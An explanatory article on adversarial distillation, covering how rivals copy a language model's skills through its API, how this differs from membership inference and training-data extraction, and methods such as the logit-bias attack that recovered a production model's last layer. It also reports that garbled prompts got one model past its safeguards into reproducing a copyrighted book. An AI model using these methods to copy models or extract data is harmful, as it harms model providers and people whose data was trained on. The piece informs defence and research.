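# Protecting an AI model's capabilities from theft through its API

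## How a model can be copied by asking it questions

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers devised it to turn large models into small ones that cost less to run, and AI companies routinely use it on their own products. But anyone who pays to query a commercial model can also save its answers and train a second model on them. The second model will pick up some of the first one's abilities, even though the first model's files never leave the company's computers.

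During 2026 several American companies reported that competitors were copying their models this way on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the best-known disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The companies object partly because a rival cheaply gets what cost them a great deal to develop. They are also concerned about safety. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of hacking, where a student model could learn a teacher model's skill at cyberattacks without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse to help with them.

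### What the provider keeps and what it sends out

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The company that runs the model and sells access to it, here called the provider, keeps the weights and training data on its own servers. For most newer models, it also keeps the hidden reasoning, which the model writes out before its answer.

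Customers reach the model through an API, an interface that takes a request from the customer's program and returns the model's output. The output is mostly text, but it may also include tool calls, which are structured instructions for the customer's own software to do something such as run a search or edit a file. Some models can also return probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer. An older OpenAI guide, *Using logprobs* (2023), describes another setting that adds up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Five tokens are a small part of the distribution, since a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

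Providers send out much less of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the customer gets either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer cannot read but their program can send back in the next request. OpenAI has a similar policy. Its customers pay for the reasoning tokens and can see how many there were. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer would see about a seventh of what the model wrote, plus a summary on request.

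### Distillation step by step

Distillation from text alone takes four steps. One question from Anthropic's documentation can illustrate them all: "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?"

1. **Choose the prompts.** They should cover the skill that the student is to acquire. For this skill, a short program could write out thousands of similar questions with different numbers. Nobody needs to know the answers in advance. *KD4MT*, a survey of distillation in machine translation, makes the same point about that field: *KD4MT* (2026) notes that the student's builders need only source sentences, because the teacher supplies the translations.
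2. **Collect the teacher's answers.** A program sends each prompt through the API and saves what comes back, in this case a sentence stating that the greatest common divisor is 21.
3. **Filter the pairs.** The builders throw out refusals, broken text and wrong answers. This answer is easy to check: 21 goes into 1071 exactly 51 times and into 462 exactly 22 times, and 51 and 22 have no common factor. Most tasks lack so simple a test, and filtering can be a large part of the work. In a letter to the US Congress, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes, OpenAI described Chinese pipelines that combine synthetic data with "large-scale data cleaning" and further training on preferences.
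4. **Fine-tune the student.** Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. The student starts out able to read and write, and the saved pairs push it toward the teacher's behaviour.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For one pair, *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) gives it in its simplest form:

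loss = −log p(answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. At each position, the student processes the prompt and the answer so far, and the training program looks up the probability the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote next. Suppose the student assigns 5% to "21" as the final number and 30% to "7", which divides both numbers but is not their greatest common divisor. With natural logarithms, the token "21" then adds about 3.0 to the loss. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to make "21" more likely. If many such adjustments raise its probability to 60%, the token adds only about 0.5, and at 100% it would add nothing. The loss for the whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

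In words, the loss falls as the student assigns more probability to exactly what the teacher wrote, whether or not it is correct. If the teacher had answered "7", the same procedure would have trained the student to write "7", which is why the builders filter the replies first. The loss also does not distinguish a student that has learned to find divisors from one that has memorised a reply. A single pair teaches little more than the reply. With thousands of pairs that use different numbers, memorising becomes a poor way to lower the loss, and a student that picks up something like the general method will do better on new questions.

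The wording of the answer matters for the same reason. If the teacher's text includes the working (1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is seven times 21), the student is trained to reproduce each step too. Hidden reasoning consists of such steps, and OpenAI describes it as especially valuable training data because it can contain information missing from the final answer.

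### Why probabilities teach more than answers

The classic form of distillation gives the student the teacher's whole probability distribution rather than saved text. This difference affects how many questions a copier has to ask.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean worked at Google on networks that classify images and sounds. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), they proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn. They argued that people wrongly identify this knowledge with the model's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move to a network of a different shape. Much of the mapping lies in the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot.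 The label "BMW" alone leaves this information out. The full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, shows the new network (the student) how the original (the teacher) ranks every alternative for each example.

Very small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution first. A network computes a raw score z for each class and gives the class a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T is normally 1. If two classes' scores differ by 10, the higher-scoring class is about 22,000 times likelier at T = 1 but only about 1.6 times likelier at T = 20. The student trains on the flattened distribution and uses T = 1 after training.

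They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one that learned from the labels in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The comparison probably flatters distillation somewhat, since the network with 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They removed every 3 from the images on which the student trained, so that it never saw one. After they corrected a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. What it knew about threes had come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. (They did choose the correction to give the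 best result on the test set.)

Distillation also helped on a commercial task, speech recognition. Hinton and colleagues averaged ten models to make a teacher, which classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single model. A distilled model the same size as the single model reached 60.8%, more than 80% of the improvement.

Matching the teacher fully is harder for language models than for digit classifiers, because the counterpart of a class is a complete answer and there are far too many possible answers to list. The student would have to minimise a sum over all of them, with each answer's loss weighted by the probability the teacher gives it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found a practical substitute when training translation models. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept its high-scoring outputs and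 trained the student on those as ordinary data. The four steps above apply the same idea to a teacher that belongs to someone else.

A saved answer therefore captures only a small part of what the teacher contains. If the API samples answers according to the model's own probabilities, the average loss over many answers approaches the full sum, so a copier can partly make up for the missing probabilities by asking more questions. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. Someone who sees only sampled answers would need roughly a million draws to notice that possibility. An API that returns only text therefore makes copying more expensive but does not prevent it.

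### Permission

Distillation is not improper in itself. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces the idea to 2006 work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, and cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of the teacher's performance. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions.

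For a time, OpenAI sold distillation as a service. *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) announced a product that let customers store the answers of a large model such as GPT-4o, review and filter them, and use them to fine-tune the smaller GPT-4o mini. The whole process ran on OpenAI's platform, and the model being trained was also OpenAI's. The company is now closing the fine-tuning service this depended on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to use it since May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

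Distillation is adversarial when it is done without permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. An adversarial copier typically has covert or indirect access, sees only the teacher's outputs and often breaks the developer's terms of use. The copier need not be malicious, although the Forum writes of "malicious actors". A company that broke a provider's terms to build a rival chatbot with excellent safeguards would still be distilling without permission.

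The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the outputs they receive but forbids them to use those outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The ban exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. It also exempts fine-tuning OpenAI's models through OpenAI's services. The general ban was still in force in October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported. The agreement does not define "compete", so it could be disputed whether the ban covers, for example, a small model that a firm builds to answer its own customers' emails.

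Developers' practice is also less one-sided than the 2026 disclosures might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, so whether this use was permitted depends on the licence terms, not on access to the model.

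### Copying by query and stealing the files

A thief could also break into a provider's systems and take the weight files. That is a different crime with a different result, and it is outside the subject here. Someone with the weights has the model itself and can run it the same day, given enough hardware. Someone with a pile of saved answers has training data. They still need a base model to fine-tune and the computing power to do it, and they end up with an approximation. Its quality depends partly on how many outputs they collected and how much computing power they have, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. (Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for all copying by query, including attempts to work out the weights themselves from a model's answers.)

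Espionage and copying through an API also require different defences. In 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described measures against espionage: offline systems for proprietary technology, fingerprint scans at office doors and a network that blocks outside connections unless someone approves them. These measures don't stop a customer who sends requests through the API. In July 2026, OpenAI disrupted an organised attempt to extract its models' reasoning. It found that the operators had obtained the material by interacting with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

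A provider can keep its model's weights secret because customers don't need them, but it has to release the answers customers pay for, and those answers can also be used to train a copy. Qualities that make an answer useful to a customer, such as correctness and clearly explained steps, tend to make it a better training example too. A single request seldom reveals whether the customer plans to train a model on the answer. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that distillers had sent in bulk. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which an ordinary business customer could also have requested.

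## Why protecting capabilities differs from protecting training data

Distillers use a model's API to copy what the model can do, while other attackers use it to find out which data the model was trained on. Researchers have studied both problems since at least 2016. Differential privacy is a defence against the second that comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it does little to stop distillers, as do most other measures that keep training data private.

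Training data consists of particular records, such as a patient's file, an email or a page of a novel. A capability is a general way of responding, and it has to work on requests that nobody has sent before. Most of the other differences follow from this one:

| | Training data | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider protects | Particular records | Skill at a kind of task |
| When an attack succeeds | The attacker learns something about a record because the model trained on it | A student does better than it would have done without the teacher's outputs |
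| What one answer can give away | A whole record | One training example out of the thousands a student needs |
| How to measure the loss | Compare training records with similar records the model never saw | Compare students trained with and without the teacher, for a given number of requests |
| Which defence fits | Limit each record's influence on training, and filter the answers | Limit and watch the volume of requests, or change the outputs |

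### Three ways to expose training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The answer alone can do harm. If a hospital builds a model from the files of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's file was among them learns that person's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained "shadow" models to imitate the target. Because they had chosen the shadow models' training records, they could see how the probabilities differed between records a model had trained on and records new to it. They then trained another model to recognise the difference. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models built with Google's training service and 74% against those built with Amazon's, using 10,000 retail records, where guessing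 would have scored 50%.

Large language models are harder targets, partly because developers often train them on the data only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test one of the strongest known attacks. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and under realistic conditions the attack stayed below 0.7. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuned models are more exposed, and *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826.

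Training-data extraction goes further, since the attacker gets the model to write out records they did not have. This is possible because training sometimes stores a passage in the weights almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT produce text like that of ordinary web pages instead of conversational replies. They checked the output against nine terabytes of public web data and recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in queries.

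Later models have leaked most of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and their outputs contained 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but one of 258 randomly garbled versions of the instruction got past its safeguards, after which it produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter. That book is an extreme case, since most of the experiments on the eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. All four models are old by now, but *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes commercial models as vulnerable to such attacks.

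A capable model can guess a predictable sentence without having memorised it, so a match between its output and its training data does not prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. The paper tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. Given the beginning of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for unseen articles as for articles in its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were guesses.

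Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to an input. For a face-recognition model, the attacker adjusts an image until the model is as confident as possible that it shows a certain person. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that the result can be a recognisable portrait. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that this attack takes about 20,600 queries for one face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the training data. The portrait shows the features that the model associates with the person and, as Shokri and colleagues point out, is not an actual training photograph.

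### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to include some randomness, usually in the form of added noise. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a certain record and the other does not. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

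Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, adding or removing one record cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. (Practical systems mostly use a looser version with a second number, δ, which allows for a small probability of exceeding the limit.)

To apply this to membership inference, let S be the set of trained models that would lead an attacker to conclude "this record was in the training data". Suppose the attacker wrongly reaches that conclusion for 1% of the records that were not in the data. The attacker can then correctly reach it for at most 1.1% of the records that were if ε is 0.1, and at most 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee offers no practical protection.

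The differential privacy guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the trained model, so an attacker cannot weaken it by sending more requests. If a distiller trains a student model on a million answers from a differentially private teacher, the student will reveal no more about any one of the teacher's training records than the guarantee allows. But the guarantee does not stop the distiller from copying the teacher's skills, which is what the distiller wants.

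A model's skills survive the removal of any single training record. For example, a model could learn to find greatest common divisors from thousands of worked examples, and it would still answer 21 for 1071 and 462 if one example were removed. Differential privacy limits the effect of that one example but lets the model learn what the examples have in common. One record can make a result likelier by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 11% when ε is 0.1. For k records, the limit grows to e^(kε). With 1,000 records, that is e^100, a number with 44 digits, which is no restriction at all. The definition has to be this permissive about groups because otherwise a model could learn nothing from its data.

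Shokri and colleagues made the same distinction when they defined privacy for their own work. If a model learns a link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can use the model to draw conclusions about people whose data the developer never had. The developer cannot prevent this, because any model that generalises will support such conclusions. Shokri and colleagues therefore counted as a leak only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Capabilities fall entirely within the general knowledge that this definition excludes.

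The noise added in private training can make a model less accurate, which would make it less useful to paying customers as well as to a distiller.

### Why deduplication and filters also miss

Developers often remove duplicate texts before training, because models tend to memorise what they see repeatedly. This does not always protect even the training data. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open model Pythia trained with and without deduplication and found that both emitted memorised text at similar rates. At 6.9 billion parameters, memorised text made up 0.596% of the output with deduplication and 0.548% without. Deduplication should not protect against distillation at all, because a second copy of a text adds little to a model's skill, and removing it leaves that skill intact.

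Some providers also filter answers for copyrighted text. Such a filter can check each answer separately because a single answer may contain the whole leak, such as a phone number or a page of a novel. It would detect nothing in an original, correct explanation of why 21 divides both 1071 and 462.

A single request seldom reveals that someone is distilling a model, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) examines requests in large batches. This approach can conflict with customers' privacy.

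### Three goals of copying

"Copying a model" can mean recovering the model itself, reproducing its outputs or matching its skill at a task. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these goals.

Nobody can recover a network's exact weights from its outputs alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it changes no output. A copier can at best build a network that gives the same output as the original for every input. Jagielski and colleagues came close to this with small classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with 12,500 parameters, they needed about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For one with 100,000 parameters, they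 needed about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images. The method needs raw scores at very high numerical precision, and it works only on networks with a single hidden layer.

A copier may also settle for a model that agrees with the original on the inputs that matter, including the original's mistakes. Such a copy is useful for planning an attack, because an input that fools a close copy will probably fool the original too. Ordinary training is poorly suited to producing this agreement. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier with the same random starting point as the original and the same order of examples. The copies still agreed with the original on only 93.7% of the test images, because small random differences in the hardware's arithmetic changed the result of training.

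Equal skill is the easiest of the three goals, since the copy does not have to share the original's mistakes. If a teacher wrongly gives 7 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a faithful copy should also answer 7, while a skilful one should answer 21. Distillers who discard wrong answers before training are clearly after skill. They may not need many queries, at least for simple tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Jagielski and colleagues had a teacher that classified 95.75% of test images correctly. Their student reached 87.98% after 250 queries and 93.29% after 4,000. (It also had the teacher's own training images, without their labels, which few real copiers would have.)

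A student's score can overstate how much it gained from the teacher. In a larger experiment, the teacher had trained on a billion Instagram images and scored 84.2% on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. The best student, which learned from the teacher's labels for about 130,000 images, scored 64.5%. The same method with ImageNet's public labels gave 62.5%, so querying the teacher added only two percentage points. This comparison separates what came from the model under attack from what the attacker could have obtained without it, as Cooper and colleagues do with unseen text when they measure memorisation.

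The loss also depends on what the copier is able to do. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, ask anyone who claims that a defence works to state three things about the copier:

- the query budget, which they define as the total number of API calls
- the data budget, or number of different prompts available
- what the API lets the copier send and see

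Someone copying a model who can make more API calls than they have prompts can use the extra calls to, for example, repeat a question when the first answer is poor. Most published tests of defences have not accounted for this.

### Recovering weights by algebra

The early research on model extraction aimed mainly at the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 how little this could take when an API returned exact probabilities. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability p. The conversion is easy to undo:

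ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + β

The attacker chooses each input x and learns p from the API, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. With d + 1 queries, the attacker can solve for all of these unknowns, as long as none of the equations can be derived from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs. The attacker sends (0, 0) and gets back a probability of 0.269, which makes the left side of the equation −1. Since both inputs are zero, β must be −1. For (1, 0) the API returns 0.731, which makes the left side 1, so w₁ is 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.182, which makes the left side −1.5, so w₂ is −0.5. After these three queries, the attacker can predict the model's answer to any input without paying for another query. For example, the sum for (1, 1) is 0.5, so the probability is 0.622.

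Tramèr and colleagues extracted models of this kind with 41 queries on average. The number depends only on how many inputs a model has, so a model trained on a huge dataset is no harder to extract. They also tested the method on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's commercial service. Extracting one that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

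They used the same kind of model to explain why differential privacy does not defend against extraction. A training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, because no record influences the result. Yet the model answers 0.5 to every query, so the left side of the equation is always 0, and d + 1 queries reveal that all the weights are zero. They suggested that one might apply the guarantee to the weights instead of the records, so that the answers would not distinguish a model from one with slightly different weights, but they left open how to do this. Even if it worked, it would probably be a poor defence against distillation, because a student model with slightly different weights can be just as capable.

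Large language models have too many weights, in too many layers, to solve for them all this way. However, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This layer takes a list of h numbers from the layers before it and turns it into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and an h of at most 8,192. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can find h by collecting more than h lists and counting the directions. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is the true value of h. The same calculation yields the layer's weights, apart from a linear transformation that the outputs do not determine.

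OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, rather than a complete list of scores. But its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five beside a fixed reference token. They recorded the values, subtracted the bias they had added, and moved on to the next four.

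In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", researchers recovered, with OpenAI's permission, the last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they determined only the hidden dimension, h, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the values of h and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

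OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, rejecting requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped returning log probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted log probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

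Carlini and colleagues obtained one of the model's many layers. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to recover a second layer, and they left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation. So far distillation looks like the greater threat, since the campaigns disclosed in 2026 relied on it.

### Where the two problems overlap

A copied model can contain some of the original's training data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel logistic regression, an uncommon type of model that stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them. An attacker who copies such a model by solving equations also recovers the stored examples, because they are among the unknowns. From a model that stored 20 handwritten digits, the researchers reconstructed images that clearly resembled the originals.

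Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed to attack its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of the face-recognition model, then ran model inversion on the copy locally. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries that inversion through the API would have needed.

Neither experiment involved a language model, though something similar could happen with one. If a teacher's answer contains a memorised phone number, the student trains on it. Ordinary answers probably contain little memorised text, since ChatGPT seemed to output almost none before Nasr and colleagues found their special prompt. Still, even a very low rate could leave some private data in millions of answers for the student to memorise.

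Some attacks on training data also take many requests. Model inversion took thousands per face, and Ahmed and colleagues sent thousands to get past GPT-4.1's safeguards. Limits on the number of requests can therefore protect training data as well as capabilities.

Withholding probabilities also helps protect both capabilities and training data. Shokri and colleagues tested returning only the most likely classes, or rounding the probabilities, as defences against membership inference, and Tramèr and colleagues considered the same steps against extraction. According to Jagielski and colleagues, any of these measures defeats their method for recovering a network directly, but only weakens methods that train a student model on the API's outputs. In their ImageNet experiments, returning only the five highest probabilities for each image made almost no difference. A student trained on those five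 had the correct category among its own top five guesses 85.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for one trained on all 1,000.

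## What distillers collect and how much capability it transfers

Developers train a language model in several stages, and a distiller can use a stronger model's outputs in all of them. During pre-training, the model gains its general knowledge by learning to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. During supervised fine-tuning, it imitates selected examples of good work. During reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. In published experiments, some students (models trained on a stronger model's outputs) roughly doubled their scores, while others lost skills they already had.

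### Answers, grades, tasks and records of tool use

The simplest material distillers collect is finished answers, which they mostly use for supervised fine-tuning. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes an early example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it again.

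Distillers also collect reasoning for the same stage. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some ask a model to write out its steps while it solves hard scientific problems. Others submit reasoning they already have and ask the model to criticise and improve it. If the student model produced that reasoning, the corrections will address mistakes it makes.

Distillers can also use a strong model to clean data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes distillers using American models to remove duplicates and junk from text before pre-training, and to find subtle errors in reasoning before fine-tuning. The teacher's judgement then shapes what the student learns, even though the student may never see a sentence the teacher wrote.

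Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A short program can check that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. CNAS contrasts such easy cases with converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every feature, where judging the result takes a capable judge. A distiller can ask a stronger model to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as the reward. Hiding the stronger model's reasoning does little to prevent this, because the student learns from its own attempts and the distiller may need only one number for each. Some distillers also ask the model to explain its grading criteria and how it spots errors, which gives them more text to train on.

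The Forum also describes a method that needs no grades from the teacher. The distiller collects the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompts and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell them apart. The student then earns a reward for answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's.

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of problems, and a strong model can write them. It could, for example, produce thousands of short programs, each with a bug and a test that passes only once the bug is fixed. The distiller doesn't need to collect solutions, because the student finds them during training.

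To copy the abilities of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, distillers collect records of whole tasks. Each record shows which files the model opened, what it changed, which errors came back and what it tried next. The provider cannot withhold the tool calls, because the customer's software has to execute them. In a related case, Reuters reported that researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

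In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names the skills each company took. For DeepSeek, these include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions. Moonshot collected material on software engineering and mathematics, and Alibaba was also interested in customer service dialogue.

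### From copying style to copying skill

Copying a model through its answers looked much less promising in 2023 than it does now. That year, Gudibande and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, for which they fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving unless the training data contained many examples of the same kind of task. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters had mistaken for accuracy. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary ones.

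Reasoning models changed what distillers collect and how much capability it transfers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to write about 800,000 worked solutions, which it filtered for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models on them without any reinforcement learning (TheSequence, *The Trace Is the Teacher*, 2026). One of the six, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Much smaller collections also worked. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. This roughly doubled its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students.

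One reason for the difference is that base models had become much better. Student models in 2023 lacked knowledge that ChatGPT had, and a limited set of answers could not supply it. By 2025, base models had already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, so a few examples could show them how to use that knowledge by working at length, checking the result and starting again after a mistake. A student that improves after only 1,000 examples must have had most of the necessary skill already. The training text also now included the steps leading to each answer, and builders could concentrate on problems with checkable answers and discard the wrong solutions.

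Training on a teacher's outputs may not improve the student at all. In *DistillGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 68.4% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems before distillation and 67.8% after training on the outputs of Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. When the training data contained the answers without the working, the student's score fell to 31.4%, probably because it had learned to reply at once, without the steps it needed to get the answer right.

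A company that wants the best possible model is unlikely to stop at fine-tuning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training small open models on mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone usually raised accuracy more than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning raised it most.

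They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation spreads the student's attempts over a wider range of approaches. Many still fail, but with enough attempts the student solves problems it could not solve before. Reinforcement learning makes correct solutions more common by rewarding them, but only if the student sometimes finds one. Distilling the student first therefore gives reinforcement learning correct solutions to reward on more problems. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek built R1 in a similar way, with three cycles of fine-tuning on model-written examples and reinforcement learning.

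### How much hidden reasoning adds

In an internal study whose results it published on November 20, 2026, OpenAI examined how much more a student model learns about hacking when it sees the teacher's hidden reasoning. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what customers normally see, which is final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. The other was given the teacher's exact reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the teacher's work consisted of programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, so the study also tested whether harmless work can teach skills that are useful in an attack.

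After supervised fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then gave the students additional training with reinforcement learning and tested them with different inference budgets, meaning the amount of computing a model may use while it works on a task. The student with the exact reasoning now led only at the largest budget tested. At smaller budgets, the student that had learned from ordinary outputs was ahead. (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* puts the result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted "at higher inference budgets".)

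OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results only partly support this, since the advantage disappeared at most budgets after the students went through reinforcement learning. But the largest budget may matter most for safety, because an attacker with a valuable target can afford to run a model for a long time. Because the study used ordinary outputs as its baseline, it measured what the hidden reasoning adds, not how much a student can learn from the outputs every paying customer receives.

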